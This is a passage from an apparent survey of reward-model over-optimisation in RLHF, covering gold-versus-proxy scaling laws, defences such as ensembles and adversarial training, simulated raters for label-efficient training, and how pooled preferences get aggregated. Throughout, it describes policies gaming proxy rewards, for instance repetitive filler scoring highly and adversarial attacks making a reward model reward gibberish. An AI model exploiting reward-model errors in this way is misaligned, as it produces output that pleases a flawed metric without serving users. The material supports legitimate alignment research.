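Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, point out that the usual best-of-n formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. The d in that law is therefore better read as a measure of how many samples best-of-n drew.

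Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the law predicted the new gold scores well. This is better evidence than a close fit to the original data, because the team had tried several formulas, and one could have matched by chance. The law for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training. The team kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

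They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. This is inconvenient because developers see only the proxy score in ordinary training.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline in gold reward.

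More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times in training made no difference to the gold score, but using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected, though they tested only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both.

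Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it did no more than stopping early would have. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings, and Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two. Their gold scores looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

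Random noise in the proxy slows the rise in gold score but does not reverse it. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then choosing responses with high proxy scores selects equally for quality and luck. Each extra point of proxy score therefore brings half a point of gold score. The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors grow as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that has learned that longer answers are better, which holds for the answers it was trained on but not for very long ones. They attribute most of β to errors of this kind.

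### Newer measurements of data, judges and policies

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for how the gold score depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, where they found that the highest gold score grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

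Their explanation treats optimisation as choosing the best of many random draws. If quality is normally distributed, the best of m draws is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, and M comparisons are enough to rank about √(2M) responses. Under this model, increasing the data a hundredfold, from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the attainable gain by only about a quarter. The model also implies that training should stop at a KL divergence proportional to log M. Stopping sooner forgoes improvement the data could support, and training further risks over-optimisation.

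The measurements clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, which fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). The main experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so the law still needs testing on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between that accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found cases where the relation reverses. Their proxies were AI judges that compared two stories. Some were trained on labelled examples to give only a verdict, and others were trained by reinforcement learning to reason first. The reasoning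 judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size tested, but the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched settings.

A reasoning judge could come to agree more often with the gold model and yet train a worse policy. One judge's agreement rose from 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 300-step version was worse.

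The same experiments complicate the earlier finding about policy size. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, a 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the two smaller policies near the end of the run. Under a verdict-only judge, larger policies reached higher gold scores. How much policy size matters may therefore depend on the judge.

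### Defences tested against a gold model

Many researchers have used a gold model to test remedies for over-optimisation without hiring human raters. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

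Suppose the five proxies give one response scores of 9, 2, 1, 2 and 1, and all give another 2.5. The first response has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, because one proxy has badly overrated it. The second has the higher minimum score, 2.5 to 1. The second also scores higher under a variance penalty with a multiplier of 0.5, which lowers the first response's score to −1.6 and leaves the second's at 2.5.

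In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, both cautious rules prevented over-optimisation. The plain mean also prevented it with clean labels, but not after the team flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. For proxies with 44 million parameters, the final gold score was about 30% higher with ensembles than with single proxies when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. These gains include whatever the single proxies lost after their gold scores peaked.

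With PPO, the cautious ensemble rules also needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent over-optimisation. A KL penalty used alone had to be 20 times stronger, and it noticeably lowered the final gold score. But an ensemble can't help when all its members make the same mistake, which probably happens often when they share data and architecture.

Yang and colleagues estimated uncertainty within a single proxy and subtracted it from the score. This also reduced over-optimisation in best-of-n, and it worked when combined with ensembles. In one extreme example, an unprotected proxy scored a response that repeats "quality and quality and ensure" at length at 7.1, while the gold model scored it at −0.9.

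Another approach is to keep the proxy accurate as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) does this by periodically retraining the proxy on its original labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. On a summarisation task, a small policy trained this way beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time according to the gold model, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the figures were 70.4% and 57.0%.

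The reweighting may not account for most of the improvement, because the method also measures the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. The weights were also close to 1. Because the raw probability ratios vary enormously, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into a weight of about 1.014.

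Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for a proxy's errors before optimising a policy against it. They trained a separate policy to write responses that one proxy scored well and a second scored very badly. They then added about 1,000 of these responses to the proxy's training data as rejected answers and repeated the process once. This barely raised the peak score from a 70-billion-parameter gold model and mostly delayed the decline, while using about three times the usual computation. The delay is still useful to a developer who has no gold score and can't tell where the peak is.

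Researchers can also track agreement between the proxy and gold reward models directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures it every 50 steps on responses the policy has just written. This shows whether a remedy has kept the proxy accurate on the responses it scores during training.

### Would people give the same curves?

All of these results concern how well one model can substitute for another. They apply to human feedback only to the extent that the gold model's errors, uncertainty and disagreements with its proxies resemble a person's.

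Gao's gold model labels a given comparison the same way every time, but human raters do not. Over-optimisation still occurs with some label noise, and Coste and colleagues observed it with a quarter of the labels flipped. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, the peak still followed their law, though less closely. Neither kind of noise fully matches human error, because raters who share a liking for confident prose err in the same direction, and more labels will not average those errors out.

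Similarity between the models is harder to correct for. Gao's gold model, proxies and policies all came from the GPT-3 family, and Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 throughout. If the proxy and gold model share an error, a policy that exploits it raises both scores, which counts as an improvement and makes over-optimisation look milder than it is. Over-optimisation does not depend on this similarity, though, since Coste and colleagues found it with a gold model built on LLaMA and proxies built on Pythia.

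Gold models also make mistakes, and the proxies learn them from the labels. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers was "A pothole", followed by a muddled explanation. The gold model scored it at 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, "A sponge", so the experiment counted "A pothole" as an improvement.

Deliberate attacks reveal much larger errors. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the model they had used as gold, they got it to reward gibberish in the middle of a long text, and human judges disagreed with it on 83% of the adversarial pairs. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, including some from the same Skywork family as Ackermann's gold model, on pairs of a sound answer and one designed to exploit reward models. On average, they scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. Training a policy against a proxy doesn't directly target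 the gold model's errors, so it will probably expose fewer of them than an attack would. Still, the gold score is least trustworthy at high KL divergence, where the laws make their most interesting predictions.

Some researchers therefore add a second judge. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) counts a policy as hacked if it improves according to the gold model but gets worse according to GPT-4. Raychev and colleagues used a larger Qwen3 model to compare stories from their two kinds of policy, each taken at the point where the gold model rated it highest. The Qwen3 model chose the verdict-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, which is no clear preference. In one setting, 94% of that policy's stories opened with the same line, which a judge comparing two stories at a time is unlikely to detect.

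Real human preferences can provide a partial check on over-optimisation. Lambert describes splitting a set of preferences in half, training a reward model on each half, and optimising against one while monitoring scores from the other. This requires no extra labels, although two models trained on the same raters' choices will share many errors. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) had three people vote wherever GPT-4 changed its preference when two responses were shown in reverse order. This evaluation was limited to 300 prompts, and it compared finished policies, which gives little information about how they changed during training.

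*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to repeating Gao's measurement with people. It collected 10,000 human comparisons, and policies trained on a reward model fitted to them over-optimised. Over-optimisation did not appear when GPT-4 replaced the people as a consistent rater, although GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with one another (65% against 66%). It reappeared when a quarter of the simulated labels were randomly flipped.

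Label noise can't be necessary for over-optimisation, because Gao's perfectly consistent labels also produced it. But the AlpacaFarm result suggests that consistent oracles make reward models look safer to optimise than they are with real raters. Human data therefore give some direct support for the rise and fall of quality, but the fitted values of α and β describe particular reward models. A developer who used these values to decide how long to train on human feedback would probably stop too late.

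## Simulated raters in tests of label-efficient training

The gold reward model design also lets researchers test how few human choices a training method needs. Testing this with real raters is expensive, because a method that picks its own comparisons needs new labels for every setting and repeat run. One of the studies below allowed 50,000 comparisons per run, which would cost $15,000 at the $300 per 1,000 that Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers for AlpacaFarm. Most researchers therefore use a simulated rater.

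### How the simulation works

A typical experiment repeats four steps:

1. The method under test takes a prompt, samples several responses and proposes two of them for comparison.
2. A reward model that the method cannot inspect scores both responses.
3. The simulator turns the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and draws a choice at random.
4. The method learns from that choice alone.

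The method receives only the choice, which is one bit, and not how likely that choice was. The experimenter periodically compares the method's responses with a baseline policy's on new prompts and records the win rate. If one method reaches a given win rate with 2,000 choices and another needs 20,000, the first is ten times as label-efficient at that win rate.

Theorists call this problem a contextual dueling bandit, where the prompt is the context and the comparison is the duel. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one. For suitably smooth reward functions, they prove an upper bound on how far their method's policy can fall short of the best one. In the simplest case, the bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of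 comparisons, so halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons.

### Game scores in place of raters

Simulated raters are older than RLHF for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play seven Atari games and control eight simulated robots without giving them the score. A rater compared two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the agent trained on the output of a reward model learned from these choices. The raters were people, mostly contractors, in some runs, while in others a program looked up the true reward in each clip and always chose the clip with the higher reward.

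On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 choices nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward. Agents trained on 1,400 of the program's choices did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before a high score.

Human choices were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's, depending on the robot task. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human choices worked about as well as 5,500 of the program's or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 of the program's. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human choices sometimes did worse because the contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace. Each human result comes from a single run, so the ratios are rough.

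The two kinds of rater differed more in a few tasks. The agent trained on human choices never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human choices played better than one trained directly on the score with the same algorithm. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which a simulated rater that follows the score cannot do.

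The team also tried to save labels by asking about the clips on which several reward models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used a synthetic rater for most of their experiments on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They found that selecting clips by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random, and they dropped it.

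### Checking simulated raters against people

No game score exists for a language model's answers, so the simulator has to model human judgement, and researchers have to check that model. Dubois and colleagues ran several training methods twice, once with simulated raters supplying both the labels and the final grades, and once with people doing both. They simulated the raters with a pool of 13 AI judges that differed in their underlying model, their prompt and the examples in the prompt. They flipped a quarter of the pool's choices during training but not during grading.

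The table gives win rates against OpenAI's Davinci003 model, in per cent, with standard errors of just under two points.

| Method | Simulated raters | People |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best of 1,024 responses | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on best-of-n responses | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Starting policy (10,000 example answers) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred responses | 36.6 | 37.9 |

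The order is the same in both columns. The rank correlation across 11 systems was 0.98, although that set included GPT-4 and an untuned LLaMA model, which are easy to rank. Among only the systems the team had trained, it was 0.94.

The sizes of the gains matched less closely. PPO improved on the starting policy by 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with people, but fine-tuning on best-of-n responses gained 5.2 points in simulation and only 1.4 with people. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses made almost no difference in simulation and lost 6.4 points with people.

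A single GPT-4 judge predicted the human ranking of methods less well than the pool did, even though it agreed with people about as often. It ranked best-of-1,024 well above PPO, while people ranked PPO higher. The judge was too consistent, scoring 0.10 on a measure of how far one answer departs from the majority of three others, compared with 0.35 for people. The pool scored 0.26 without flipped choices and 0.43 with them.

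The noisy pool simulates human raters more realistically than the single GPT-4 judge, but it trained a worse policy. When people did the grading, PPO won 43% of comparisons when trained on the noisy pool (slightly less than the starting policy), 50% when trained on the GPT-4 judge, and 55% when trained on human labels. A simulator that reproduces human inconsistency is useful for comparing methods, but a developer who wants a policy to deploy would do better with a consistent judge or human labels.

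In AlpacaFarm, every method learned from comparisons of the starting policy's responses to the same 10,000 instructions. The validation therefore provides little evidence about methods that choose their own comparisons, even though these methods could save the most labels.

### Choosing which responses to compare

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested label-efficient training methods with a simulated rater in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They built the rater on Gemini Pro and trained it on Anthropic's public datasets of human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. It predicted about 75% of held-out human choices correctly in each dataset. Two choices sampled from the rater for the same query agreed about 62% of the time on average.

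The second figure shows how noisy the simulated rater is. If the simulator prefers one response with probability p, two draws agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a typical query, 62% agreement corresponds to a p of about 0.745, or a reward difference of about 1.07. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the simulator was probably noisier, although it and the contractors judged different responses.

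For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a much smaller model, wrote 100 candidate responses, and the method chose two for comparison. The method's own reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks that took Nano's internal representation of a response as input. The networks started from different random weights, and a penalty kept each network's weights near their initial values, so their predictions differed where there was not yet enough data to determine the reward.

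Double Thompson sampling was the most successful way to choose the pair. It picks one of the ten networks at random and takes the response that network scores highest. It then does the same for the second response, repeating the draw if the two responses are the same. Suppose six networks score response A highest, three score B highest and one scores C highest. The method compares A with B about 71% of the time and never selects the other 97 candidates. As the networks come to agree, it stops using queries on responses that they predict will be poor.

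An alternative rule, infomax, picks the pair for which the networks' predicted outcomes differ most. Learning with infomax was fast at first but later fell well behind, perhaps because the rule also selected responses that had no chance of being the best.

Dwaracherla and colleagues had each method's reward model pick the best of 100 new Nano responses, then measured how often the simulator would prefer that pick to an ordinary Nano response. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many queries to reach the level that random pairs reached with 30,000. The language model never changed, so the reduction in queries applies to training a reward model to select good responses.

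### Updating the policy as choices arrive

The same group later trained the language model too, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The simulator was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The method updated the reward model and the policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, after every batch of 64 choices. For each prompt, it sampled 16 responses and queried the simulator on the pair whose outcome was most uncertain according to an ensemble of 100 small networks. This infomax rule had done less well in the earlier study, but here the policy generating the responses kept improving, which may have left fewer poor responses to waste queries on.

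In earlier online methods, continuous updating had caused performance to collapse after a certain number of batches. The training signal for each response was its predicted chance of beating the other response in the pair, minus one half, so the two signals were equal and opposite. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to every signal, and the collapse no longer occurred.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 choices, all between responses from the original policy. Some of the tenfold reduction in choices comes from training online, since online training with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline RLHF.

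The paper also projects a thousandfold gain at one million labels, and that figure is an extrapolation. The team fitted each method's results with the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. The offline data stopped at 200,000 choices, while the projection concerns what offline RLHF would achieve with one billion, 5,000 times as many. Under this formula, halving the share of comparisons that a policy loses takes 2^(1/b) times as many choices. That is 1,024 times as many if b is 0.1 but only about 320 if b is 0.12 (both values are illustrative), so a small error in the fitted exponent can change the projected saving severalfold.

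### Two kinds of oracle, two rankings

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such results depend on the simulator. Its method, SEA, trains a summarisation policy with DPO as choices arrive. SEA selects one response by Thompson sampling, then pairs it with the candidate for which the outcome of the comparison is most uncertain. Its ensemble also labels about 30% of the training pairs without using any queries.

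SEA replaces double Thompson sampling with its own rule because the two suit different situations. When a chatbot asks its users to choose between two answers, both should be good, and double Thompson sampling did best by that standard. Paid annotators can be shown a poor answer without harm if the comparison is informative, and SEA's rule produced better final policies in that setting.

In the main experiments, the oracle was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that always chose the response with the higher score. To reach a given win rate, SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many queries as online DPO with unselected pairs. Two earlier methods for choosing informative data, APL and XPO, were also tested. With the smallest policy, which had 1 billion parameters, APL beat online DPO clearly and XPO beat it slightly. APL did not clearly beat online DPO with the largest policy,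 and XPO did worse than online DPO with the larger policies.

The team then replaced the reward model with GPT-4o-mini as an AI judge. APL learned quickly at first, but online DPO overtook it. XPO now finished ahead of online DPO, and SEA remained the best. Liu and colleagues note that the curves became more variable, probably because the judge's choices are partly random. The judge also has different preferences from the reward model, so the experiment cannot show whether the randomness or the different preferences changed the order. In either case, a modest lead under one simulator is weak evidence that a method is better in general.

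*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) saves further queries by using the oracle only for some prompts. Twenty small reward networks each vote for the best of 20 responses to a prompt. If the votes are widely split, the oracle labels a pair of responses. Otherwise the ensemble labels a pair, and the policy trains on both kinds of label. The oracle agreed with 76.4% of the 6,381 ensemble labels checked. The networks train only on the oracle's labels, so mistakes in the ensemble's labels do not feed back into later votes.

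AERO uses the same deterministic Skywork oracle as SEA for labels and for its main win rates, but adds AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges the responses. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates in per cent, with the number of oracle queries in brackets.

| Policy | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1 | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
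| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1 | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7 | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

AERO matched or beat SEA with about a third fewer queries, but both methods need more computing than online DPO because they generate ten times as many responses. On Llama-3.2-1B, AERO used about 160 GPU-hours over three runs, compared with about 67 for online DPO. The extra computing is worthwhile only if people, rather than a reward model, supply the labels.

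### One oracle for training and grading

In the DeepMind studies and in most of the SEA and AERO experiments, the oracle that supplied the training labels also determined the win rates. If that oracle overrates responses with bullet points, a method that learns to use them sooner will have a higher win rate, and the difference will appear as greater label efficiency.

The win rate is the right measure of how fast a method learns a rater's preferences. But the patterns in a reward model's scores may be easier for another neural network to learn than human preferences are. If so, the test will underestimate the number of labels needed. The win rate also does not measure whether people would like the responses more.

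The obvious remedy is a separate judge, and AERO's results show that using one can change both how methods rank and how much they appear to improve. Singhal and colleagues ranked four methods by the oracle's win rate and by AlpacaEval 2 at three stages of training for each policy. The correlations between the two rankings were all positive but ranged from 0.40 to 1.00. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 17.0 before training, 17.2 after AERO, 17.7 after online DPO and 15.8 after SEA, with margins of error of about 1.5 points. The same policies had gained more than ten points on AlpacaEval 2. Neither result shows what people would prefer.

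Sharing an oracle also hides some of the cost. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried several settings for each method and kept the best performers. Asghari and colleagues saved many versions of the offline policy and kept the one with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. These comparisons are free with a simulator and are left out of the label counts, but human raters would have to be paid to make them. One way to limit this cost is to tune the methods in simulation first and use the results to narrow the settings tried with people, as AlpacaFarm did.

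### Choices that fit the learner's formula

The DeepMind simulators sample their choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, and the methods under test fit their reward models with the same formula. The methods therefore start with a correct model of how the rater chooses and only have to estimate the rewards. Human choices would also include cyclic preferences and mistakes unrelated to the difference in quality, which the formula does not account for.

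Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Under the plain formula, a rater picks a response that is worse by 5 points of reward only 0.7% of the time. The allowance raises this to 5.6%. Without it, each such mistake counts as strong evidence and adds 5.0 to the learner's loss, while a correct choice on the same pair adds 0.007. Label-efficient methods may be especially vulnerable to these mistakes because they learn from few choices.

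Drawing the simulated rater's choices at random helps somewhat, because it stops the learner from relying on a rater who never contradicts himself. It does not test the formula, because the random choices follow the formula exactly. The deterministic oracle in SEA and AERO departs from the formula, but it does so by being more consistent than any person. An AI judge is a harder test because its choices need not come from a reward function, so SEA's experiment with GPT-4o-mini is more informative on this point than its main results.

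As another safeguard, the DeepMind team makes the simulator much larger than the learner, because human preferences may be more complex than anything the learner can represent. SEA and AERO do the same, with an 8-billion-parameter oracle and a learner's reward model of about 0.4 billion parameters. This rules out the easiest case, in which the learner could copy the simulator exactly. But a large simulator's preferences can still be simple, and Gemini and Gemma come from the same company, so their preferences may be based on shared assumptions that people don't hold.

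### One simulator for many raters

Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret their simulator's inconsistency as disagreement within a pool of raters, because one person asked the same question twice would seldom change their answer. This interpretation works for a single query. If three quarters of a population prefer response A, a randomly chosen member picks A with probability 0.75, and the simulator can reproduce that probability.

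The interpretation is less convincing over many queries. The simulator draws each choice independently, as if a new person answered every time. Real annotators label hundreds or thousands of pairs each, and one who likes short answers will favour them throughout. If that annotator labels most of the early batches, the method will learn a preference for brevity and use it to choose the next comparisons. A simulator that draws choices independently cannot reproduce this error. AlpacaFarm's 13 judges are closer to real annotators because each has its own tendencies, although they represent a varied group rather than particular people.

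Some of the simulator's randomness may come from patterns in human preferences that it failed to learn, rather than from disagreement among people. Its training makes it uncertain wherever it cannot predict the human choice, whatever the reason. Even an observer who knew its exact probabilities could predict its choices at most about 75% of the time, which is roughly how often the simulator predicts human choices correctly. The patterns it missed therefore become noise that no method can learn. In this respect, simulated choices may be harder to learn than real ones, and some methods may do better with people than the experiments suggest.

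None of the four language-model studies of query selection tested its method with human raters. At AlpacaFarm's rates, the labels needed to repeat the tenfold comparison with people would cost about $6,000 for the online method and $60,000 for offline RLHF. A cheaper trial could train each method on 20,000 human choices, which would cost $12,000 in total, and pay people to grade the two resulting policies. This would show whether the online method still does better with real raters, but not whether its advantage is tenfold.

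## Why one person's preferences supply no oracle

A reward model fitted to pooled labels can roughly stand in for a crowd of raters, but it is much less useful when a policy has to suit one particular user. An oracle for that user would have to score any new response according to what the user wants, and stay accurate as training changes the responses.

No user could score enough responses to serve as the oracle, even though users can judge any response and know better than anyone whether it suits them. Each of Ziegler's runs used two million scored responses. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 5,600 hours to score them, or nearly three years of full-time work. Any practical oracle therefore has to be a program or a network that scores responses on the user's behalf.

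Such an oracle might be missing for two reasons. The user may have a stable reward function that nobody else can query, in which case more data and better questions should bring a trainer closer to it. Or the user may have no such function, because their preferences depend on the occasion, contradict one another or change over time. Somebody then has to decide which of those preferences count. Chaudhari and colleagues describe an "oracular reward" that is inaccessible in practice, and add that even its existence is an assumption open to challenge.

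### Short answers for everyone

Suppose 60% of users always want short answers and 40% always want long ones. A trainer collects many choices between a short and a long answer but doesn't record who made them. The short answer wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model puts its reward ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 above that of the long one. A policy that maximises this reward writes short answers for everyone, including the 40% of users who always want long ones.

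A KL penalty does not solve the problem. If short and long answers start out equally likely, the best policy under the penalty writes short ones 98% of the time with β = 0.1 and 60% of the time with β = 1. Because the policy has no information about who is asking, the 60% mixture gives users the length they want only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a policy that always writes short answers does so 60% of the time.

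The reward gap is misleading in another way. A gap of 0.41 normally indicates a weak preference, but here every user has an absolute preference, and the gap reflects how evenly users are split.

Unlabelled choices would look the same if nobody had a fixed taste and every user picked the short answer 60% of the time. They would also look the same if each user wanted short answers on 60% of topics and long ones on the rest, with the topics varying by user. The table shows how often two choices would agree in each case.

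| What users want | Two users, same question | One user, two topics | One user, same question twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always want short answers, 40% always long | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone picks short 60% of the time, at random | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Everyone wants short answers on their own 60% of topics | 52% | 52% | 100% |

If users have fixed tastes, each user's answers agree across topics, so labels that record who made each choice reveal that tastes are fixed. Two answers from each of many users are enough to show this, and ten answers from one user are nearly enough to classify that user. A user who chose at random would have only a 0.6% chance of picking the short answer all ten times.

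A trainer cannot tell from a user's labels whether the user chose at random or has tastes that vary by topic, since both give 52% agreement across topics. To find out, the trainer has to ask the same question again. This test is imperfect because users may remember and repeat their first answer, and their tastes may change if the gap between the questions is long.

If users choose at random, no policy can do better than always writing short answers, so personalisation doesn't help. If each user's tastes are fixed, a policy tailored to each user can be right every time instead of 60% of the time. If tastes vary by topic, the policy also has to learn which topics each user wants covered at length.

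### What pooled training computes

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model learns from pooled choices in general. They call anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model "hidden context", including a rater's identity or a momentary lapse of attention. Their theory therefore treats disagreement between people and noise within one person alike, and the two are also indistinguishable in unlabelled data.

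A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pairwise comparisons provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that measures the average probability that a response beats another. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly selected pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores.

With two responses, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but a third response can change the result. Suppose the trainer adds an answer of medium length. The 60% who like short answers rank them short, medium, long, and the other 40% rank them medium, long, short. The short answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. The medium answer beats the short one 40% of the time and the long one always, for an average of 0.7. The long answer averages 0.2. The policy writes medium answers for everyone, although 60% of users prefer short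 ones.

The majority could prevent this by lying. If they claimed to like medium answers least, the short answer would still average 0.6, while the long answer would rise to 0.5 and the medium answer fall to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters whose choices are used to train a pooled reward model may have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

A Borda count also barely reflects how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grants then adds an average of 1.2 units per user. But only 20% of users would choose the response that mentions them, so its pooled reward is 1.39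 lower than that of the response that doesn't, and training removes the information.

Collecting more comparisons would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value of each response from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. They also found that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden variation affects every response independently and in the same way. Random slips of attention may roughly meet this condition, but differences in taste do not, because someone who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike the next.

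A trainer can at least detect that people may be judging by different standards, though not who wants what. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range can suggest that standards differ. They used Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text of a response accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the team combined them.

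### How well can outsiders judge?

Separating the users' data does not give a trainer any user's opinion of a new response. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well existing reward models could predict that opinion. It used 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society from an earlier dataset, each asked by a different user. Each question came with about five criteria derived from that user's stated needs. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote one response that met the criteria and one designed to avoid them.

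Five annotators rated the responses on a scale of 1 to 5. For meeting the user's criteria, the preferred responses averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 across the three subjects, and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. Both kinds were generally good answers, but the preferred ones averaged at least 4.89 for helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55.

A reward model is correct on a pair if it scores the response that meets the criteria higher than the other, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the main test, the models' input included the question and the two responses but no information about the user.

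| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the user's criteria | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The best general model stayed below 76% because much of the difference between the responses depends on facts about the user that it did not have. It beat chance because many personal criteria overlap with ordinary good advice. For example, one user with a problem at work needed help communicating with a supervisor, which a sensible adviser would cover anyway. If a model settled some pairs this way and guessed the rest, a score of 76% would mean it settled about half.

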